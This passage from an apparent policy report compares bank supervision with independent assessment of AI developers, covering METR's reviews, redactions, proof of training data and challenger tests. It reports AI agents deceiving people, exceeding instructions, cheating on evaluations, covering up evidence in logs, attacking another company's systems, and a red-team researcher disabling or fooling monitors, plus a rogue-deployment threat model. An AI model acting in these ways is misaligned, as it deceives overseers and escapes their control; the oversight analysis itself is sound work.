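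Staff are much less reliable on how much AI speeds up work. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, research might not speed up as much, because experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and they may fail.

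Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that carefully collected views of staff and managers are among the best evidence on acceleration, particularly for models the public can't use. It criticizes Anthropic for publishing a fourfold productivity figure with almost no detail about the survey behind it. An examiner who can read the questionnaire and the raw answers can judge how far to trust such a figure, as METR did in May.

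Outsiders have also tried to estimate from public figures how much coding agents raise researchers' output. Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

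| What the figure measures | Figure | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' estimate of their own speed with the best internal model | 12 times | Informal polls |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic's published statement |
| Effective output of each researcher | More than 2 times | Kwa's calculation from the code figure |
| Rise in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | Scores of released and unreleased models |
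| Overall improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | METR's judgement from all its evidence |

A company could use any of these figures to describe how much faster it had become, and each might be accurate. A supervisor would need to set the definition before asking for the records.

### The public claim and the private report

Anthropic produced public and private versions of its August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, it stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accordingly reported that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

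According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures for one leading indicator that they implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

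The public sentence may have been true. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that guess is right and the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. But a reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have learned that the company thought the factor might have passed two.

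The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that, based on the later assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed it.

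Only someone who could read both documents could have discovered the gap between the two versions; testing a model would not have revealed it, however deep the access. The public heard about the gap almost twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee it, could have requested an outside review but had not.

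### How far readers can rely on redacted evidence

METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most of the evidence METR had found most informative was redacted, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information.

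Much less was redacted from earlier reviews. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, justification, balance between commercial and public interests, and effect on any disagreement. METR found them small and reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material on how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. The public report then disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but did not give the figure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

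The subject of the November assessment made heavier redaction likely. The best evidence that a company has found ways to improve its models faster is a description of those ways, which is also what its competitors would most like to read. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. This is a safety argument, but the company also benefits commercially from keeping the information secret.

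METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, which makes a summary harder to accept, even from a trusted assessor. METR's own team did not agree unanimously on the estimate of about two, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

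Outsiders can therefore rely on some parts of the assessment more than others. They can examine the benchmark trend and the alternative results METR published. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but readers have to take more of this on trust. The 80 per cent attributed to AI is a subjective estimate. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration deserves the most caution, because it concerns the future and Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

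METR disclosed other facts that help readers judge its work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank gains nothing in a backtest by failing to produce a day's figures, and by the same logic any claim Anthropic makes about that division should count as unchecked.

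Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is weak confirmation, since a company may welcome a finding that its products are improving quickly.

A committee of the British parliament has asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. In that letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argues that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still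 show it to the committee in confidence.

Byrne's argument is sound, but limited. Bank examiners routinely read commercially sensitive files, and the public accepts that they don't disclose the contents because they work for a public authority. A parliamentary committee is less well equipped to interpret measurements from a training run, and would probably need technical advisers with access to them. But a second group of readers would reduce the dependence on METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

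### Investigating a model that has misbehaved

METR's acceleration study needed records far more than it needed models, but an investigation of misbehaviour is likely to need both. METR's July 2026 proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, concerns AI agents that take sophisticated actions against people's intentions. It outlines the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access this might require and how investigators should share their findings.

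Suppose that an agent working on a test breaks into another company's computers. Each question an investigator might ask calls for different access.

| Question | Access likely to be needed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The full transcript, including its reasoning and instructions, and logs from the affected computers |
| Would it do the same again? | The same model version and software, with permission to rerun and vary the episode |
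| Had it done so before? | Permission to search the logs of other sessions |
| Did training encourage it? | The rules for rewarding similar tasks, with examples of attempts that scored well |
| Did staff have any warning? | Earlier test results, internal messages and interviews |

If a developer supplied only the transcript, the investigator could describe the incident but not explain it. The model's own account of its reasons would not be enough, since that account may be mistaken or deceptive. The investigator can rerun the model without one instruction to see whether the behaviour stops, then check the training records for signs of where it came from.

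Developers replace models, delete logs and change software, so an investigator who arrives three months after an incident may be unable to recreate it. A supervisor could require developers to preserve the model version, its settings and the relevant logs as soon as they discover an incident, even if no one has yet decided who will investigate.

### Checking the records themselves

All of this assumes that the records are genuine and complete. Staff can forget to record something, show only some of the files, or alter them. An examiner can ask two people about the same event separately, or compare a log with evidence from another department, such as the bill for computing power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could not make these checks for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* because they worked solely from Anthropic's internal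 report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

A developer can also make later changes to a file detectable by calculating its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and giving that code to an outsider. If the file an examiner receives a year later has the same fingerprint, nobody has edited it since, though it may have been false from the start.

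In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check called proof of training data. It is a procedure that a developer uses to convince a checker that certain data produced a certain set of weights.

1. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the code, the settings and regular checkpoints. It commits to the transcript with fingerprints, and commits in advance to the random numbers it will use.
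2. The checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each on the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two may differ slightly, because the same calculation can come out a little differently on different chips.
3. The checker also looks for signs that the model recently saw the listed data. For a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text that it hasn't seen.

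To illustrate the last step, suppose that between two checkpoints the model's loss (its prediction error) falls from 3.10 to 2.95 on the listed text, but only from 3.10 to 3.05 on similar unseen text. The extra fall of 0.10 is evidence that the model trained on the listed text. If both losses had fallen by 0.05, the checker would suspect that the developer had trained the model on other data. This check takes little computation because the checker only has to run the checkpoints, not train them.

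Repeating the training is expensive, so a checker can repeat only a sample of it. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 intervals and the checker repeats 10, at about 1 per cent of the cost of the original run. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the checker has about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 1 per cent. The method is therefore better at confirming broadly what data a developer used than at finding a small, deliberate addition. Small additions can matter: Che and colleagues needed at most 128 examples to restore most of a model's supposedly deleted knowledge of biology.

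In the 2023 experiments, the checks caught all the attacks known from earlier work on such proofs, but the models were far smaller than frontier models. Proof of training data is still a research method, and using it on a frontier model presents three further difficulties. The checker, or someone the checker trusts, has to see the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material, so the developer would have to store every attempt and score. And a proof for one run gives no information about runs the developer hasn't declared.

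If an AI agent can change its own logs, even an honest developer may hand an examiner a false record. Bank examiners have never faced this danger, because a credit model can't edit the file of loan losses. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect the tools that record AI systems' actions as carefully as they protect critical security systems. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Developers therefore need to store the logs where the agent can't write to them, and an examiner should check that before relying on them.

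## Challenger models and comparisons across firms

An examiner who relies on a firm's records may repeat the firm's mistakes. Bank supervisors deal with this by answering the same question again using a separate method and checking whether the answers agree. The second answer often comes from a challenger model, a model built for the same task by people who did not build the original.

### What a disagreement can show

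Several other checks resemble a challenger model. A benchmark is any outside figure used for comparison, such as a credit agency's rating, and it doesn't require building a model. In a replication, someone rebuilds the same model from its documents and data. If the results match, the documents are accurate, but the rebuilt model contains every bad design choice in the original. A backtest compares predictions with what later happened. The builders of a challenger choose their own data and method, so they can expose a bad choice before any borrower defaults.

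Suppose a bank's model and a challenger both rate 10,000 home loans.

| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults predicted by the bank's model | Defaults predicted by the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 32 (0.4%) | 36 (0.45%) |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 18 (0.9%) | 64 (3.2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 100 (1.0%) |

The challenger predicts 50 more defaults than the bank's model, 46 of them among the self-employed, so an examiner should read those borrowers' files first. The bank may have built its model mostly on salaried borrowers and missed how unsteady other incomes are. Or the challenger's builders may have used national data, while this bank lends to the self-employed only if they put down large deposits. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. Nor does the close match on salaried borrowers prove that the bank's predictions for them are sound, because both teams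 may have left the same recession out of their data.

A bank's validators can build their own challenger, which can be much simpler than the model they are checking. They have all the access they need, but they also use the bank's data and share its interest in a low estimate. In January 2012, JPMorgan could use its old value-at-risk (VaR) model as a challenger to the new one, and the old model's figure was twice as high. A gap that large was a good reason to go through the new model's spreadsheets line by line.

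### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve builds its own challenger models for its yearly stress test, which projects how much each of the largest American banks would lose in a severe recession. According to its *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation*, these models use detailed data on each bank's portfolio but generally not the bank's own models or estimates. The Federal Reserve describes this use of independent loss estimates as unique among regulators.

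In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reached 10 per cent, house prices fell by 30 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total. Their combined ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, still far above the minimum of 4.5 per cent. The Federal Reserve normally uses these estimates to help set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra capital requirement.

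The Federal Reserve can form its own view of a bank's losses without the bank's model, but it needs a great deal of data about the bank's loans. Inspectors have to find out what is wrong with the bank's model, because the loan data alone doesn't show it.

Banks objected that they couldn't see how the supervisor reached its figures. Hintze (2026) recounts that industry groups sued in 2024, complaining that opaque models produced volatile results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025) describes a related legal criticism that the Federal Reserve should have invited public comment on the models and scenarios because they amount to binding rules. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress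 Testing Framework*.

The Board approved the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) summarizes them. The Board will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and it will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging will start in 2028, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level.

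Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, had made the case for secrecy a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and take out temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but wouldn't last in a real crisis. He also expected banks to neglect their own risk management and copy the supervisor's, creating a "model monoculture" in which everyone misses the same danger. Banks would object where a model was too harsh but not where it was too lenient, he argued, and the Board could not undo publication if it turned out to be a mistake.

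Barr calculated that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have projected banks to have about $115 billion more capital left at the end of the 2024 or 2025 test. The Board said changes to its revenue model largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

Some early evidence supports Barr's prediction that public consultation would slow changes to the models. The Federal Reserve left them largely unchanged for the 2026 stress test because they were open for public comment, and it froze banks' capital buffers until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation that publication was bound to cause. But one transitional year is weak evidence, and nobody can measure how much banks exploit the published models until banks have had a few years to do so.

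A supervisor of AI developers has more reason than the Federal Reserve to keep its tests private. A developer that obtains the questions can train its model on the answers, whereas a bank that reads the Federal Reserve's equations must still change its loans or hedges to benefit. But the banks' complaint about fairness would also apply to AI, since a developer that fails a secret test cannot show that the test was faulty. The supervisor could publish its methods and retired questions, and keep the current questions private but let outside experts inspect them in confidence.

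Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants a bigger change. According to 鲍, he thinks the stress test should stop setting capital requirements and become a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. A test of that kind would suit AI better, since AI supervision has no equivalent of a capital requirement.

### Forty-three banks and the same portfolio

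Supervisors can also check banks' models by comparing them with each other. Every year the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, describes a set of imaginary investments and asks each bank to estimate their risk with its own model. The latest exercise covered all 43 EU banks with an approved internal model for market risk and used portfolios built from 105 financial instruments.

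EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures disagreement by the interquartile dispersion:

dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1)

A quarter of the banks' estimates lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. If Q1 is €0.86 million and Q3 is €1.14 million, the dispersion is 0.28 ÷ 2.00, or 14 per cent. The last column of the table follows from the average dispersion.

| Risk measure | Average dispersion | Q3 as a multiple of Q1 |
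|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR (based on a past period of turmoil) | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge (losses from defaults and downgrades) | 43% | 2.5 |

Banks therefore disagree most about rare events, for which they have the least data. Their VaR estimates have converged since 2021, when the dispersion was 27 per cent.

A disagreement can also have an innocent cause. In the 2024 exercise, the banks' valuations of the currency instruments had a dispersion of 19 per cent, even though valuing an instrument is usually easier than estimating its risk. This was in large part because banks had interpreted the instructions for currency forwards (agreements to exchange currencies at a later date) differently. After the EBA clarified the instructions, the dispersion fell to 3 per cent. AI developers' test scores could similarly differ if one allowed its model ten attempts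 at each task and another allowed only one.

The EBA also collected a year of daily profits and losses from each bank and calculated VaR from them by a single method. The dispersion usually fell but didn't disappear, so the banks' choice of method explains only part of it. Stressed VaR depends heavily on which crisis a bank chooses, and results tended to be closer among banks that used 2008–09.

National supervisors receive a list of the unusual results and take them up with the banks. The EBA (2026) says that the supervisors considered most of the deviations justified, but a few remain unexplained. The exercise doesn't require access to a bank's model, but the EBA has to trust that each bank ran the model it uses to calculate its actual capital requirements. The exercise also can't reveal an error that every bank makes, so the fall in dispersion since 2021 may mean that the models improved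 or only that they became more alike.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Banks have little reason to understate the risk of hypothetical portfolios, since they hold no capital against those portfolios. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) looks at real loans. When several banks lend jointly to one company, each separately estimates the company's probability of default (PD), and the largest banks must report their estimates to American supervisors. The estimates should be similar, because a company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it.

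The two economists compared 15 banks' PD estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the reporting banks' median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, the lowest bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median, and the highest bank's were 69 per cent above it. For a borrower with a median PD of 1 per cent, that would mean estimates of 0.75 and 1.69 per cent.

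Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower, its reported probability of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the reported probabilities of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by a third.

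The link between low capital and low PDs remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it doesn't seem to arise simply because bolder banks both hold less capital and worry less about defaults. It was also stronger for privately owned borrowers, where there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimate. And the PDs of banks with little capital explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that their lending staff knew things the reported PDs left out.

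Plosser and Santos state that their results concern bias relative to other banks, not accuracy in predicting defaults. The bank with the highest risk estimates may have overestimated its risk. The title of their published paper, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), replaced "quality" with "inconsistent", which better describes what they measured. The German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig provides stronger evidence on accuracy because it compared estimates with later defaults, and its findings are consistent with theirs.

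An examiner with complete access to one of these 15 banks could not have seen that its estimates were lower than other banks' for the same borrowers. The supervisor needed one number per loan from every bank to see that. But Plosser and Santos warn that once banks know a supervisor is looking for outliers, they have a reason to report what they expect other banks to report. This would be a danger for AI too. Developers that expected a comparison might all adopt the same tests, and their agreement would then be very weak evidence for their safety claims.

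### Candidates for AI

To challenge a developer's safety claim, a supervisor needs a second set of tests, or some other way to find out how good the developer's tests are. A bank uses its risk model to measure its loans, and a developer uses its tests to measure its AI model, so the tests are the counterpart of the risk model. The supervisor therefore doesn't need its own frontier model for comparison, which no supervisor can afford to train.

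| Candidate | Nearest practice in banking | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own test suite | The Federal Reserve's stress-test models | Queries to the exact model, with safeguards off for claims about capability |
| An independent rerun of the developer's tests | Replication | The questions, grader, scaffold and settings, plus queries to the same version of the model |
| Reference models with planted flaws | None | Open weights for practice; altered copies of the developer's own model for a realistic trial |
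| The same assessment of several developers | The EBA's yearly exercise | The same kinds of model access, records and staff answers from every developer |

Supervisors wouldn't have to write their own software for running tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk, which runs large numbers of tests in the cloud. METR has released it openly, and at least one government unit uses it. Keeping the tests secret would be harder, because a supervisor that queries a closed model normally sends its questions to the developer's servers. The developer would have to agree not to store the questions, and the supervisor would need some way to check that it hadn't.

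A disagreement between two test suites about a model's capability is more informative than a disagreement between two credit models. If a model's success rate at hacking tasks is 10 per cent in the developer's tests and 40 per cent in the supervisor's tests of similar difficulty, the higher figure is usually the better guide, because a model can't repeatedly succeed at something it is unable to do. If the supervisor's figure is lower, its testers probably did a poorer job of drawing out the model's ability.

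The higher score is not reliable if the AI agent cheated to get it. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. The supervisor therefore needs to read the transcripts before relying on the higher score. Relying on the higher score doesn't work for claims about a model's dispositions, because the model may behave well in one test suite and badly in another, and both results may be accurate.

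A rerun of the developer's own tests is cheaper but can't expose a badly designed test. It can catch mistakes, missing results and a model version that doesn't match the one in the safety report. The supervisor has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 per cent of 200 tasks. If each task is an independent trial, the usual 95 per cent margin for the difference between two such runs is:

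1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) = 0.059

A rerun result of 15 per cent would be within this margin of about six percentage points, but 25 per cent would need explaining. If the developer won't allow a rerun, the supervisor can at least regrade the original transcripts, much as the EBA recalculated VaR from banks' daily profits and losses. Regrading requires records but no access to the model. It would show whether the original grader was too lenient, but not whether the developer withheld some runs.

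### Measuring the auditor

Reference models are used to test auditors rather than developers. Researchers have already built models with planted objectives. With a larger collection of them, a supervisor could measure how often its own examiners or an outside assessor miss a known flaw.

Suppose an auditor examines 20 models with planted flaws and 20 without, finds 14 of the flaws and wrongly accuses two of the sound models. The hit rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The auditor then examines a real model that the supervisor thinks has a 10 per cent chance of containing such a flaw. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is:

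(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6%

If the auditor reports a flaw, the chance that it is real is only 44 per cent, so the supervisor should ask for more evidence before acting. The supervisor needs both measured rates to judge how much to rely on a report of a flaw or a clean report. The rates would be rough, since 14 successes in 20 are consistent with a true hit rate from about 46 to 88 per cent. If the true rate were 46 per cent, a clean report would lower the risk of a flaw only from 10 to about 6 per cent.

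The rates may also overstate the auditor's ability, since planted flaws can be easier to find than accidental ones, particularly in a small open model. The developer could make the trial more realistic by planting flaws in copies of its own model, provided that somebody else chose the flaws and kept the answers. When METR assessed whether AI agents might attempt harmful actions, it considered companies' experiments with deliberately altered models but didn't put much weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. That is sensible for estimating how often real models misbehave, but altered models can still be used to measure how well an auditor finds flaws.

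METR has used a similar method to test a developer's monitoring. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to beat monitors that read this reasoning. This kind of trial requires access to internal systems and permission from the developer to attack them, but not access to the weights.

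### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) is the closest thing so far to a common examination of AI developers. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then published a single report on all four.

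METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

- *Means.* METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
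- *Motive.* On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- *Opportunity.* Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool them.

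METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Testers could not have obtained some of the evidence by querying the models. METR's confidence in monitoring depended partly on details of the models' architecture, which showed that they couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also depended on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the written reasoning to look legible. Four similar statements are stronger evidence than one, but training records would be stronger still.

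METR had comparable material from four competing companies but tried not to invite prominent comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

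These were reasonable concessions for a voluntary pilot, and in return METR could publish its report without the companies' approval. But readers lost the main benefit of examining several firms at once, because they learned that the quality of monitoring varied but not which firm's was worst. A developer with poor monitoring therefore had little to fear from publication, and its customers had no reason to ask it questions.

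The pilot's exit rule is a more serious weakness. Any company could withdraw without announcement at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. A company that saw a damaging private report could have left, and the public would not have known that it had ever taken part. The EBA's exercise doesn't have this problem because it covers every bank with an approved model. METR's *Progress Report*, written for the organisation's supporters, calls the assessment the most rigorous of its kind to date. That may well be true, but readers can learn little from the assessment about any companies that may have withdrawn.

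A supervisor could still compare developers without publishing a ranking. The EBA sends its list of outliers to the authorities that supervise the banks concerned, and an assessor could confidentially give a public authority a comparison that names the developers. The authority could then ask the developer with the weakest monitoring why it differed from the rest. There are only four developers, and the median of four firms is a much less reliable standard than the median of 43, so the authority should treat the answer as the start of an inquiry.

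A supervisor could also copy the EBA's method without access to any developer's model. It could give every developer the same open-weight model and ask each to measure that model's hacking ability with the tests it uses for its own products. If three developers reported a success rate of about 40 per cent and the fourth reported 10 per cent, the fourth developer's tests would probably be too weak, and its claims about its own models would deserve more suspicion. Developers might try harder than usual because they knew the supervisor was watching. The supervisor would also need records of how each developer had tested its latest release, to see whether it had made the same effort.

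## Giving access without giving away the model

One objection to deep access is that assessors who examine several developers can learn things about each that its rivals would like to know, as METR's staff did when they examined four rival developers at once. The other objections are that the weights could be stolen, trade secrets could leak, and the developer's staff would have to spend time helping assessors. The strength of these objections depends on the kind of access and on whether the assessor has to take anything away.

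### How strong the objections are

Theft of the weights is the worst outcome, because the developer can't undo it. An assessor who only reads a model's answers would find it hard to steal them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a defence that Anthropic has adopted, which is to limit how much data can leave its servers. This works because weights take up far more space than text. If a criminal broke into the servers and sent out the weights disguised as replies to an assessor, a two-terabyte model would take 32 years to steal at 1,000 tokens a second and about two bytes per token. Disguising them as replies to every customer would be far quicker, since a developer's servers can produce about a terabyte of text a day, but refusing access to assessors wouldn't prevent that.

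If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte activations per token, an assessor who receives them all gets two megabytes per token, a million times as much data as the text. Activations can reveal some of the model's weights, because some steps inside a model just multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. Anyone with enough matching inputs and outputs for such a step could work out the table by solving simultaneous equations. The developer can reduce this risk by running the assessor's tools on its own servers and returning only the results.

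| Access | What an assessor could leak | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | News of an unreleased model and what it can do | Weak, but stronger if the safeguards are off, because a thief could use the account to commit crimes |
| Log-probabilities | Clues to the model's size and internal design | Modest |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Ways to break the safeguards | Moderate |
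| Tools run on activations | Parts of the weights, if the assessor gets unlimited raw numbers | Moderate, and weak if the assessor gets only results |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model | Strong |
| Internal records | Training methods that rivals could copy | Strong for methods, weak for logs of who monitored what |

The trade-secret objection seems strongest for internal records, given that Anthropic heavily redacted METR's findings on research speed. But a supervisor checking whether staff monitored every major training run needs dates, names and computing totals, which would be of little use to a rival.

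The objection about rivals is harder to dismiss, because no technical measure can make assessors forget what they have learned. But the four developers that METR examined all accepted this risk. The law requires bank examiners to keep competing banks' secrets, but usually only a contract binds a private assessor's staff, who may later work for a rival developer. A supervisor could require a waiting period before they do.

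Staff time is the weakest of the four objections. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic involved about 15 interviews at a company with thousands of employees. Building secure access for the first time takes more work, but the developer can reuse it for the next assessor.

### Why bank examiners now take fewer copies

American bank regulators have recently faced a similar objection. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information on its systems. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, argues that a firm inevitably loses some control over data it sends to a regulator. The firm can't see who copies the data, how well the regulator protects them or when it deletes them.

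The regulators changed their approach on 16 July 2026, more than a year after the OCC's disclosure, as ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) points out. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) (the FDIC insures bank deposits) covers material such as network diagrams, detailed results of attempts to break into a bank's systems, specific weaknesses in its IT controls, and succession plans. The process has several steps:

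1. The bank tells the examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive.
2. The examiners discuss this with the bank and decide whether they agree.
3. If they do, they choose a way to limit what the agency collects and stores. They can read the documents at the bank, view them directly on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary.
4. If they later find that they need a document for the supervisory record, they can obtain it with approval from their superiors.

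The agencies also promise to tell a bank about a serious breach of its confidential information within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this with the 36-hour deadline for banks to report their own serious breaches. Unlike that deadline, which is a binding rule, the agencies' promise can't be enforced.

BPI, a group that represents large banks, welcomed the statement because banks can keep control of highly sensitive data within their own systems. But the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) stresses that the agencies will have access to the data at all times during an examination. An AI supervisor could make the same distinction between seeing a document and keeping a copy. The closest AI equivalents of a bank's network diagrams are probably lists of working jailbreaks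 and known gaps in monitoring, which an examiner needs to read but seldom needs to keep.

When examiners read files on site, the developer keeps the evidence and could change it later. Examiners could guard against that by taking away a digital fingerprint of each file, but this would not protect them from a file that was false from the start. In August 2026, after six days on OpenAI's premises, METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

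Company laptops and reading rooms protect a developer against copying and against weak security at the assessor's organisation. But assessors can still remember what they read, and the developer may be able to see which files they open. Computing costs almost nothing, and the main costs are travel, screening and any escorts the developer requires.

### METR's rules and its two security incidents

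If an assessor works on its own computers, the developer also depends on the assessor's security. According to a February 2026 description of its confidentiality rules, METR assigns information to six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can send it prompts or read its replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff against confirming that it does not have access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

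Attackers got past some of METR's defences soon afterwards. METR (2026) regards both the theft of its API key and the later probing of its systems as near-misses.

In March 2026 a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, through an application written largely by AI. A flaw in the application turned off its login check without warning, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of METR's credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill.

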